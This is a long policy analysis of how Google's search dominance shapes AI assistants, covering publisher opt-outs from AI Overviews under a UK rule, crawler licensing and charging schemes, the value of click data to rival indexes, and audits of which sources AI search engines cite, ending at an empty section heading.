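Before 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews without leaving search had to use the nosnippet tag, which also removed its previews from search results. In 2019 a Google executive warned that showing only titles, addresses and thumbnails would cut clicks by 45%. He was arguing against a European copyright law, so he had a reason to stress the damage, but Google can't easily dismiss that loss as trivial now.

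Kyle Wiens, who runs the repair-guide website iFixit, described the difference in bargaining power in the Irish Examiner's *Google's AI search gives websites dire choice* (August 2024): "I can block ClaudeBot from indexing us without harming our business." Blocking Googlebot, however, would lose him customers. The article said many publishers relied on search engines for at least half their traffic.

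The bundling was partly a business decision. The News/Media Alliance quotes an internal Google presentation from 2024 that drew a "hard red line" against letting publishers refuse grounding in AI search separately from training, and described grounding as "evolving into a space for monetization". When a regulator pressed Google two years later, Google built a separate control within months.

### The British requirement

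In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on Google without first finding that it broke the law. The CMA finalized its first such rule, explained in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), on June 3, 2026. The rule protects anyone who puts content on the web, from national newspapers to small businesses with blogs.

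Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training and grounding, both in search and in products such as Gemini, and it may not demote their sites for doing so. It must also attribute material clearly in its AI answers and tell publishers how often people see and click their links there. For grounding in search, publishers must be able to withhold individual pages and directories as well as whole sites, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations but leave its recipes available.

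Google opposed page-level control, arguing that it would require constant recrawling and make the service inconsistent for users. The CMA found no evidence that it required more crawling, and noted that Google already accepted other instructions page by page. Google also objected to letting publishers refuse training while permitting grounding outside search. It called this free-riding, because a publisher could get traffic from AI products while refusing to help build them. The CMA did not require Google to offer separate controls for the two uses, so Google-Extended still covers both.

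Publishers also failed to get separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because the CMA thought separate controls would add complexity. Some had asked for compulsory licensing or for an opt-in system, in which Google would need permission before using a page. The CMA left general copyright policy to the government, but said it might bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if publishers still could not negotiate reasonable terms.

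The requirement also does not make Google remove pages that it used in training before the publisher opted out. Google is not allowed to pay another company to crawl a site that has refused, but it can use open datasets, apparently including Common Crawl. A publisher that wants to keep its articles from Google therefore has to keep them out of other people's archives too.

Google began testing its new setting with some British sites in June. Opting out removes both a site's text and its links from the AI features, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Google then went further than the CMA could require by releasing the setting to sites worldwide at the end of August, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*.

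The main deadline was December 3, 2026, and page-level control is due three months later, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must also publish a compliance report every six months, so outsiders can check what it says it has done.

### What opting out costs

Few of the publishers interviewed in the autumn had used Google's AI opt-out. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google had shown publishers how often their links appeared in AI answers but not how often anyone clicked them, so they could not tell how much traffic they would lose.

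One website opted out of Google's AI features to see the effect. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that clicks on the site's ordinary listings may have risen afterwards. At that 21% share, a site with 100,000 clicks a month from Google would lose 21,000 by opting out. Clicks on its ordinary results would have to rise from 79,000 to 100,000, or about 27%, to make up the loss. A single site is too little evidence to show whether such a rise is realistic.

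Opting out may give a single publisher little leverage, because the AI summary can still appear without its article. If ten newspapers report a minister's speech and one withholds its article, Google can use the other nine. The newspaper that opted out loses its link and still competes with the summary for readers. All ten would have more leverage if they refused together. A publisher with material that nobody else has needs less help from others, which may help explain why Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit $60 million while telling other publishers it was not interested in negotiating.

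On December 1, 2026, Google began releasing click data to sites worldwide. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that, according to Google, half of the sites appearing daily in its AI features had a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times links appeared) there than in search overall. The other half presumably did not, so the statistic gives little idea of the average effect. It also leaves out people who would have visited a site if the summary had not answered their question.

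Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a group of websites that he admits was not representative. The sites' links appeared in AI search features more often than before, but click-through rates fell on most of the sites. A publisher can use Google's new data to estimate what it would lose by leaving these features, but not to measure what it has already lost because of them.

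Some publishers have given up the choice by signing Google's new content deals, which do not let them opt out of AI indexing, according to Tobitt (2026) in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*. That may be a fair trade for a publisher that gets a good price. But if the largest publishers sign, Google will have less reason to worry about refusals from the rest.

The European Commission is investigating the same practices under ordinary competition law. It opened the case in 2025 because Google gave publishers no way to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and it is also examining Google's use of YouTube creators' videos for training. Unlike the proceedings over search data, this case could end in a fine. The investigation was still open in June 2026, when CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) suggested that the new setting might help Google's defence.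 The setting addresses the complaint about choice, but not payment for content that Google has already used.

### Preferences, licences and charges

The British rule applies only to Google. Three other projects, all begun in 2025, would let a site state its terms to any AI company.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences. Its drafts let site owners state which uses they accept, either in robots.txt or in the information a server sends with each page. A site could allow search and refuse AI training without knowing the name of every crawler, which would fix the main limitation of robots.txt. The drafts leave enforcement to others. If a company ignores the signal, the publisher can complain, block the crawler or sue, and whether the signal helps in court depends on the country's copyright law.

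Agreement on a standard matters to regulators too. Google warned the CMA that a page-level control built for Britain could cause problems if the industry settled on a different standard. The CMA promised to consider changing its requirement if another standard emerged.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers set a price. A site's robots.txt file points to a second file with machine-readable licence terms. The owner can offer a page free, ask for attribution, or charge each time a company crawls it or uses it in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and the magazine publisher People Inc. were early supporters. An associated organisation, the RSL Collective, aims to negotiate for many publishers at once, much as music societies collect royalties for songwriters. If enough newspapers join, this could make it harder for Google to replace one with nine others.

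A licence file cannot stop a crawler by itself. Companies that deliver web pages for publishers can block crawlers that have no licence, but once an AI company has the text, only that company's records show how often it uses the text. Charging per answer therefore requires honest reporting or an audit.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, can withhold a site's pages from crawlers that don't pay. In its pay-per-crawl system, a crawler that requests a page first receives a price, with a standard web code meaning "payment required". If the crawler agrees to pay, Cloudflare sends the page, collects the money and passes it to the site. However, Cloudflare has to recognise a crawler before it can charge it, so a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser may get the page for free.

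A charge for crawling also pays publishers poorly when the buyer resells the page. Suppose an index owner pays one cent to fetch an article and supplies it in response to 500 searches, each returning ten results. At $14 per 1,000 searches, the owner earns $7. Split equally among the ten results, that would give the article 70 cents, but the publisher would receive one cent unless the owner had to fetch the page again. This is a reason to prefer licences that charge for each use, although they are harder to enforce.

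### The danger of a closed web

If permission costs money, rich companies can buy more of it. The News/Media Alliance counted over 145 reported licensing deals between AI developers and rights holders in two years, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. A start-up could not match that, and would also have to pay staff to negotiate with thousands of smaller sites.

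Publishers' refusals can favour the market leader even when no money changes hands. In *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, a Reuters Institute study, Fletcher (2024) found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, but only 24% blocked Google-Extended. Brave says it hides its crawler because of this kind of discrimination, since a site that admits only Google makes it impossible for anyone else to build a comparable index. Brave's concern about competition is reasonable, but hiding the crawler takes away the publisher's choice.

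Blocking may also remove the best sources first. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a large collection of text used to train language models. Within about a year, robots.txt rules had restricted at least 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. An assistant with the same gap in its search index would have to rely more on sites whose publishers don't mind giving their text away, including those that publish advertising or propaganda.

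However, these studies mostly measure whether publishers refuse to let AI companies train on their sites, and a publisher that refuses training may still allow search. Their data also comes from before AI assistants routinely searched the web. The studies are good evidence that publishers treat Google differently from its rivals, but weaker evidence that assistants are running out of sources to cite.

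Publishers can also use this control to hide damaging information. The British rule covers everyone who publishes on the web, so a manufacturer could leave its advertisements available to AI Overviews and withhold a page about a product recall. The recall would still appear in ordinary search results, but someone who read only the summary might miss it. The case for a veto is especially weak for court decisions, laws and safety notices, because their publishers have a duty to inform the public.

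Publisher control could also give power to new intermediaries. If most sites leave the decision to Cloudflare's settings, Cloudflare has a large say in which crawlers can operate. It was also among the companies that urged the CMA to require more detailed controls, and it would benefit from that requirement because it sells them. A collective that licensed most of the news would have similar power over price.

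Publishers reply that free access will shrink the supply of sources too. Reporting costs money, and an article that nobody pays for may never be written. Publishers want the ability to refuse inclusion because without it they have nothing to bargain with. They deny that they want to disappear from AI answers. Carly Steven of the *Daily Mail* told a conference in October that it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are", as Abu-Fadel reports.

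This reply is strongest for original reporting, which costs a lot to produce and little to summarise. It is less effective against the worry about start-ups. Publishers could address that worry by offering every AI company the same published terms and charging by use, so that a company with a little-used assistant would pay little. RSL makes such terms possible, but each publisher can still sign a private deal with the highest bidder instead.

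## Whether a rival can build a good index without the leader's data

A newcomer with a licence from every publisher could copy their pages but would not know which pages people want. Google learns that from records of its users' behaviour. If nobody can build a good index without similar records, private competition will do little to restrain Google, and a public body will also struggle to build one. The case for making Google share its records is much weaker if a rival can manage without them.

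### The feedback loop

Suppose two search engines start with the same ten pages about a boiler's error code. One gets 160 searches a month for the code and the other gets 10. After a month, the busier engine has enough clicks to show that the manufacturer's page is more useful than a forum thread, and it moves that page to the top. The quieter engine has too few clicks to show a pattern. The busier engine's owner also learns that demand for boiler pages rises in winter, crawls manufacturers' sites more often, and finds new pages sooner. People who try both engines prefer the busier one, which then gets even more searches.

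Google staff called learning from users "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years" in an internal document quoted by the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

The loop should weaken once an engine has enough clicks to identify the best results for a query. Another million searches for "capital of switzerland" would give Google or Bing almost no new information. Clicks are also only one input to ranking. The court found that Google builds its measures of page quality largely from other sources. One is PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the links that lead to it. Google's rivals know how PageRank works and can count links themselves.

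Google, too, often has to rank results without click data. About 15% of the queries it receives each day are ones it hasn't seen before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. At 14 billion to 16 billion searches a day, that is more than two billion searches with no click history. Google has to answer them using the text of pages, the links between them and whatever it has learned from similar queries. A rival can use the same text and links, but it has seen fewer similar queries.

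### How far ahead Google is

Google collects as much click-and-query data in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years, Tech Policy Press reports, a rate about 16 times as fast. Google handles about 90% of American queries and Bing about 6%, a ratio of 15 to 1. Because the two ratios are so close, Google's lead in data must come almost entirely from having more users. It does not seem to record much more about each search, so Bing cannot catch up by keeping better records. On phones, Google has 94.9% of queries and Bing 1.3%, a ratio of about 73 to 1.

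Google's 16-to-1 lead over Bing in query volume matters most for rare queries. If Google gets a query 1,600 times a month, Bing gets it about 100 times, which is enough to learn from. If Google gets a query once a week, Bing gets it about three times a year.

The one-week sample from the American trial, in which 93% of the phrases appeared only on Google, overstates the gap between Google and Bing. Bing might have received some of the missing phrases the next week. Counting distinct phrases also gives a query typed by one person as much weight as one typed by a million. According to Google's documents, rare queries make up 90% of distinct queries but only about a third of searches.

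A third of searches is still a lot, and those searches probably have a disproportionate effect on which engine people trust. John Giannandrea, a former Google executive, testified that users "would become suspicious if they knew something existed and they couldn't find it".

Local queries are often rare because each place needs its own answer. Clicks on "best restaurants near me" in Boston don't help in Denver, and the right results can change over even a short distance. For queries about recent events, an engine has little time to collect clicks. "US Open" means golf in June and tennis in September, so an engine has to recognise the change quickly. Bing could spend a few years collecting clicks on the manual for an old pump, but people stop searching for a day's tennis scores much sooner than that.

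This favours private competition for common questions, where a rival can collect enough data by itself. The argument for compelled sharing is stronger for rare questions, but privacy filters remove many of them from the data that rivals receive. A public index without its own search engine has no click data, so it would depend on links, page text and whatever its users were willing to report.

### What more data would do for Bing

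The most detailed estimate of what sharing would achieve comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), first released in January 2025. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited Americans who searched on desktop computers and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covered 1,461 people.

When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% moved to Bing. When they offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched. After the two weeks, they asked everyone to choose again, without payment, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Many of them said it was better than they had expected. Part of Google's lead therefore comes from people never having tried another search engine.

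The extension also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of the ordinary results on each page. They rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, although the data is also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's search logs to measure how much search results improve with data. They picked 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of from the previous year and followed each for the next year. They measured quality by the top result's click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicked it. People who search for a news story on its first day may click more than those who look it up later, so the researchers counted only changes in clicking that came from Bing putting a different page first.

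They fitted a curve in which n is the number of earlier searches for a query and r is the click-through rate:

r(n) = α + β (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1−θ).

Here α is the rate at the start, β is the value of extra data, and θ sets how quickly that value shrinks. If θ were exactly 1, the curve would be a logarithm, and every doubling of n would add the same amount. The estimates were 0.0056 for β and 0.946 for θ, which is close to 1, so each doubling adds roughly half a percentage point. Another 100 searches would raise the rate by about half a point for a query that already had 100, but by about a hundredth of a point for a query that already had 10,000.

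Earlier studies of search logs found gains of a similar size. Allcott and colleagues compare their curve with a 2017 study by He and colleagues, in which going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 points. The Allcott curve gives 1.5 points for the same increase. Schaefer and Sapi found in 2023 that going from 1 search to 5,000 added 3 to 5 points, compared with 6.1 on the Allcott curve. All three studies suggest that more data keeps helping, but slowly.

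The study estimates that if Bing had Google's data, its click-through rate on the first result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks per 1,000 searches. The researchers then simulated how several policies would change Google's share of desktop searches, counting only Google and Bing.

| Change | Google's share | Effect on the average user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | None |
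| Google shares its click-and-query data | 88.9% | Gains $0.01 |
| Chrome users have to choose a search engine | 87.6% | Gains $0.07 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are and chooses freely | 75.7% | Gains $5.92 |
| The same, and Google also shares its data | 75.6% | Gains $5.94 |
| Every browser starts with Bing, then asks users to choose after two weeks | 74.2% | Gains $0.06 |
| Every browser starts with Bing and never asks | 50.0% | Loses $72.91 |

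Sharing data has little effect in these simulations because Bing's results improve only slightly, and most Google users would never find out. This suggests that shared data would not win back many searchers by itself, and that Bing's smaller supply of clicks is not the main thing holding it back on desktop computers.

The researchers call this part of their work speculative. The curve is based only on queries that were new to Bing, and it measures the benefit of click-and-query data, not other advantages of size, such as a bigger crawling budget. It therefore provides little evidence on whether a rival could build an equally broad index.

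Judge Mehta, who had an earlier version of the study, accepted that sharing might do little for Bing on desktop computers. He pointed out that the study left out phones, where Bing is much further behind and might gain more. He also expected smaller search engines to benefit most. That seems right, because an engine with very little data can double it many times before reaching Google's level. DuckDuckGo's chief executive told the court that most of the queries the search engine receives are relatively new to it.

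Microsoft supplied the logs, and three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth had advised Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. The finding on data sharing supports Google, which opposes sharing, and goes against the interests of Microsoft, which could receive the data.

Some supporters of stronger remedies also doubt that data is enough. The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), submitted to the appeals court in August 2026, argues that limited sharing could not significantly reduce Google's advantage while Google still paid for default placement. It proposes letting Google pay for defaults on only a fraction of devices, so that rivals could compete for the rest. This fits the experiment, in which people who tried Bing often kept it. In the simulations, however, a default could leave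 people worse off if they disliked it but forgot to change it.

### Comparing search suppliers

The experiment is weaker evidence about AI assistants, because their makers choose a search supplier differently. Someone who never opens Bing will not notice that it has improved, but a company choosing an index for its assistant can run the same 10,000 questions through each supplier and compare the answers. The company also has more reason to care about bad results. A person can skip them, but a Microsoft executive testified that AI products treat search results as fact. Shared data that makes a rival's results slightly better could therefore win the rival business from AI developers even if the public never noticed.

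In 2021, Apple compared the relevance of Google's and Bing's results. Google did better on all but one of the ways people reach a search engine, and its lead was particularly large for rare queries. Apple earns billions of dollars a year from making Google the default, so it had a reason to favor this result. But the trial judge, who ruled against Google, accepted the findings, and they match what Microsoft says about Bing's weaknesses. The exception was desktop computers, where the US District Court for the District of Columbia found Bing's quality comparable to Google's. A company with Microsoft's resources has therefore built a good index for at least some purposes with a sixteenth of the data.

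OpenAI's choices are more recent evidence. Nick Turley, one of its executives, testified that quality problems with an outside search provider had led the company to build its own index. By August 2026 that index apparently supplied most of the results for free users, while paying users got mostly scraped Google results. OpenAI presumably thought that Google's results were worth the extra money for at least some questions, and that its own index was good enough to serve a very large number of people.

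A useful test for assistants would keep the language model and the questions the same and change only the index. It would report results for common, rare, local and recent questions separately, because a single average could hide a rival's failure on the questions where Google's data matters most. Someone other than a supplier should choose the questions, since each supplier knows which ones its own index answers well.

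### Whether language models change the answer

Clicks are an indirect sign that a page answers a question, whereas a language model can assess the page's text directly. If someone asks for the manual for a pump that nobody has searched for before, the language model can check that the page has the right model number. It can also use the date to work out which US Open a person probably means.

Judge Mehta found in August 2024 that language models had reduced the need for user data, but he saw no evidence that they had replaced it. He repeated that view a year later. Models have improved a great deal since, and several companies now rank pages for assistants mainly by meaning. Some ranking models, including Google's RankEmbed, learned from clicks, but a newcomer can also train one on judgments from human raters or another model. Google's advantage from using clicks in ranking is therefore probably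 shrinking.

It may also shrink because people rarely click the sources in an AI answer, so assistants produce fewer clicks for anyone, including Google, to learn from. That makes it harder for a newcomer to build up its own records too. A 2025 estimate put ChatGPT at about 38 million search-like prompts a day, roughly one for every 400 Google searches, though ChatGPT has grown since.

A model can't cite a page that its index lacks, however well it ranks results. Google's index appears to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's. Apple's Eddy Cue told the court that AI companies already had good enough language models to challenge Google, and that "the only thing" in their way was the size of their search indexes. Cue was Google's witness, and Apple benefits from Google's payments, so he had some reason to make the competition sound close. Turley described the same obstacle,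 saying that OpenAI may not know that obscure sources exist. OpenAI wanted Google's data, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty.

Turley estimated that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare queries. OpenAI's goal was to answer 80% of all queries from its own index. An index that met this goal would answer about three-fifths of rare queries even if all its failures were rare ones. A well-funded company can probably build such an index alone, which is a point in favour of private competition, but it would still need Google or Microsoft for the remaining queries.

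Google's list of page addresses could help a rival more than its click data, because language models have not made obscure pages easier to find. According to a Google document that the US District Court for the District of Columbia cites, Google extracts a trillion links from the web and removes duplicates, which leaves about 100 billion to process for possible indexing. A newcomer without that information has to fetch many of the duplicates to identify them. At the Open Web Index's speed of about 100 million pages a day, fetching 100 billion pages would take almost three years, and fetching a trillion would take 27. A public index probably couldn't get Google's list, because only companies that plan to compete with Google qualify for it.

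## Whether an index owner's choices distort what assistants cite

A company that builds a good index can decide which pages in it people see. Google's rivals have long accused it of using that power to promote its own services, and the European Commission has agreed with them twice. Such favoritism is harder to detect in an AI assistant, because it cites a few sources and seldom shows the ones it left out.

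### Four causes of skewed citations

Suppose Google's AI Overviews cite YouTube, which Google owns, for most questions about bleeding a radiator, and hardly ever cite a large boiler maker's manuals. Google might be steering people to YouTube for the advertising revenue. Its ranking method might happen to suit videos, because people in them use the same everyday words as the questions. The manuals might be missing from the index. Or a marketing firm might have produced dozens of videos designed to attract citations.

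All four causes would produce the same list of citations, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Owner's commercial interest | The owner's sites do better in its own assistant than in other companies' assistants, and better than similar sites of equal quality |
| Ranking method | Sites with the same features gain equally, whoever owns them |
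| Missing sources | The page does not appear even when someone searches for its exact title |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Citations change soon after a batch of similar new pages appears |

Two causes can also work together. An engineer might choose a ranking method for good reasons, and managers might then keep it because it brings YouTube more viewers. Researchers could find out that the method favours YouTube by studying the answers, but they would need internal documents or testimony to learn why the managers kept it.

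### Measuring concentration and overlap

The Gini index measures how unequally websites share an assistant's citations. If n websites receive x₁, x₂, … xₙ citations, with an average of x̄, the index is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Suppose an assistant cites Wikipedia six times, a newspaper twice, and a forum and a shop once each. The differences in citation counts between the six pairs of sites are 4, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 0, which total 16. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 32. With four sites averaging 2.5 citations each, the denominator is 2 × 4² × 2.5, or 80, which gives a Gini index of 0.4. The index would be 0 if all four sites had the same number of citations, and it approaches 1 when one site out of many gets almost all of them.

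The index would still be 0.4 if Wikipedia and the shop swapped places, although readers would be much worse off. The index also treats two newspapers with the same owner as unrelated. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) avoids that problem by grouping news sites by owner in 77 countries. In most of those countries, a few owners had a larger share of AI citations than of web traffic. Countries with concentrated traffic also tended to have concentrated citations, so assistants seem to amplify an existing pattern.

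Jaccard similarity measures how far two sets of sources overlap. It divides the number of sources the sets share by the number of different sources in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one engine cites a manual, a forum, a video and a shop, and another cites the same manual, a newspaper and a council website, they share one source out of six, a similarity of about 0.17. The score also depends on how many sources each list contains. An assistant that cites three sources, all from a search engine's first ten results, scores only 0.3 when compared with those ten.

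### Three audits

In a study published in December 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Most of the queries came from topics trending on Google and X that summer and from related questions that Google suggested. All six AI engines spread their citations more evenly over websites than Google or Bing did, as measured by the Gini index. The difference was statistically clear against both search engines only for Gemini and Grok, which also cited very few sources. Of all the websites in the study, 38% appeared in both kinds of engine and 37% only in AI answers.

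The AI engines tended to cite pages that were easier to read, and all except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular websites. These patterns probably come from the ranking method, because they appeared at several companies with different commercial interests. But the researchers did not test whether engines favoured their owners' sites, and they recorded only the sources shown to users.

The second audit, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing for self-preferencing. In December 2025, the researchers sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search and to Gemini, and collected any AI Overview that appeared. They then compared the sources for the 7,439 queries on which all three returned sources.

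| Comparison | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary results and AI Overviews | 0.18 |
| Ordinary results and Gemini | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary results, same query twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, same query twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 |

Each product returned about nine sources, so a similarity of 0.18 means two lists shared about three. The repeated searches, on a sample of 100 queries, show that random variation explains only part of the difference. The products evidently choose sources differently, although Google runs all three.

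Low overlap alone is not a sign of bias. On a measure that gives more weight to top-ranked sources, Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with those of either Google AI product.

The finding about Google's own sites is more suggestive. AI Overviews cited google.com and youtube.com for more queries than Google's ordinary search results did, and Gemini also cited YouTube more often, by a smaller margin. The differences were too consistent to be due to chance. But assistants with no stake in YouTube also cite it often. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search services in March 2026 and found that the most cited website was YouTube on Perplexity and Reddit on Google's AI search. A ranking method that favors video could therefore explain at least some of YouTube's gain. It explains google.com's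 gain less convincingly, because that site mainly hosts Google's own services.

Grossman and colleagues also found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC and *Nature*, all of which had blocked Google-Extended. A reader who saw only Gemini's answers might have suspected Google of suppressing the BBC.

The audit covered one company at one point in time, and nobody compared the quality of the YouTube videos with that of the pages they displaced. It therefore cannot show that Google intended to favour YouTube or that users were worse off.

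Comparing how often an owner's assistant and its rivals cite the owner's sites is a better test of commercial interest. Liu and colleagues found that in China, Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received from the other services. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's sites, 13.5 times its rivals' share, and Tencent's Yuanbao gave 14.2% to Tencent's sites, 6.3 times its rivals' share.

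Even these multiples have two possible explanations. Wenxin's largest source was Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, which no other service cited. Baidu may be ranking Baijiahao too highly, or other companies may be unable to index it. Baidu could be responsible in either case. A fairer ranking would solve the first problem, but the second would remain until other companies' crawlers had access.

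The third audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, May 2026), looked for AI-written sources in the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Citations in the 2,848 responses had an overall Gini index of 0.68, and the index for individual engines ranged from 0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of websites received just one.

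These figures do not contradict the finding that AI engines are less concentrated than search engines. A Gini index depends on the questions asked and the number of answers collected, and this audit did not put its questions to an ordinary search engine.

The researchers could read the text of 19,154 of the cited pages, and their detection software classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. In tests, the software made no mistakes on 200 older human texts and 200 new AI texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23%.

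Without a comparison with ordinary search, the audit cannot show whether assistants favor AI-generated pages or cite them only because the web is full of them. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a study that suggests they may favor them. On questions about subjects such as health and money, Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even when the two ranked equally in the search results.

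The software flagged 27.8% of Copilot's sources as AI-generated, compared with 7.3% of ChatGPT's. Both engines answered the same questions from the same web, so the gap probably comes from what their indexes contain or how they select pages. It does not show that Microsoft wanted more AI-generated text, and such text may still be accurate.

All three audits are limited because displayed citations do not reveal the complete retrieval process, as Žatuchin (2026) warns in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*. An assistant can read ten pages and cite three. An outsider who sees only those three cannot tell whether the boiler manual was missing from the index or was passed over for a video when the assistant chose its citations, but the index owner's logs would show which happened.

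### From Google Shopping to the 2026 decision

Regulators can demand logs and internal documents, so they have gone further than academic researchers. In June 2017, after an investigation of more than six years, the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in search. Google had placed its own price-comparison service at or near the top of its results, while its algorithms demoted competing services. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion and ordered it to treat competing services equally. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2021, as did the Court of Justice in 2024.

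Whether Google obeyed the order is still in dispute. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google told a tribunal in June 2026 that it had stopped disadvantaging rival shopping sites. A Stockholm court disagreed in a damages case that cost Google £950 million, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*.

The Digital Markets Act turned the principle behind the Shopping case into a general rule. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not treat its own services more favourably than similar third-party services "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". On July 23, 2026, the European Commission decided that Google had been breaking this rule since it took effect in March 2024. The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results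 and games.

The Commission applied a test with three conditions: Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and appears with the search results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service more favourably. A service counts as distinct if, for example, people can use it to compare hotel prices or play solitaire without leaving the results page. It can also count as distinct if, as with sports results, Google fills it from a selected group of suppliers instead of searching the whole web.

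Most of the evidence was visible on Google's results pages. Hotel results had an interactive map with prices and filters, while competing travel sites could not link to maps of their own. Shopping results had a separate tab, and no competing service had one. Google had let competitors appear in larger boxes since 2024, but the Commission thought this did not make up for the difference.

Google replied that the law lets a search engine return results in any format, including direct answers. The Commission accepted this, but decided that a tool for comparing hotels does a different job from a search engine, whatever its format. Google also objected that nobody had shown any harm to users or competitors. The Commission answered that the DMA does not require proof of harm.

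That makes the rule much quicker to enforce than ordinary competition law, but it also limits what the decision proves. The Commission established that Google displayed its own services more prominently, without having to show that a competing hotel site would have served people better.

The fine was €460 million, about 0.13% of Google's parent company's annual revenue, though the law allowed up to 10%. PPC Land reports that the Commission took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the DMA. Google had 60 days to either give similar services equal prominence or remove the advantage from its own. If it fails to comply, it risks further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day of delay.

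Google had already begun testing changes to its shopping, hotel and flight results. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls these changes "substantial progress towards compliance". It also covers a separate fine over Google's app store. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reports that some competitors also want compensation. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the appeals Google confirmed in September concerned two other orders, on search data and its Android software.

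### Applying the test to three sources

The decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and is still discussing the proposals with the Commission.

An AI Overview automatically displays three sources and keeps the rest behind a button. The rule still covers this short list, because the DMA's definition of ranking applies even to a single result. YouTube is also clearly distinct from Google Search, since the Commission has designated it separately as a video-sharing platform. So if an AI Overview cites a YouTube video when a similar video on another site would do as well, the first two parts of the test look easy to meet.

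The third part is harder. On an ordinary results page, an investigator can see that Google's hotel map is larger than the link below it. A single AI Overview that cites YouTube as one of three sources doesn't show whether Google favoured it, so the investigator would have to study many answers. Suppose independent raters find 1,000 questions for which a YouTube video and a video on another site are equally useful. If Google's system did not favour either site, it would choose YouTube about 500 times, and the count would rarely fall below 460 or rise above 540 by chance. A count of 650 would be good evidence that the system treats YouTube more favourably. A ranking method that favours video in general could not explain that result, because both candidates are always videos.

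The test would not show Google's motive, but the Commission would not need to prove one. To impose a fine, it has to show at least negligence, and in July it found that Google "could not have been unaware" of the breach.

Favouritism also does more damage in a short list. If Google adds its own link at the top, the others move down and the last one drops off, which removes a tenth of the other sources from a list of ten but a third from a list of three. Equal prominence is a less practical remedy in a short list, since Google cannot fit eight competing video sites into three places. It could instead apply one ranking rule to every site and let auditors run tests like the one above.

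An AI Overview could legally count as part of the search engine, because it draws on the open web, or as a separate service that competes with the websites it summarises. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court interpreted "separate product" narrowly but acknowledged that it is unsettled whether AI summaries are search results. If a summary is a separate service, placing it above the ordinary results could itself be favourable treatment, whichever sources it cites.

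Article 6(5) covers only gatekeepers, so it would not stop OpenAI from giving extra citations to publishers that had signed content deals with the company.

### Pages written to be cited

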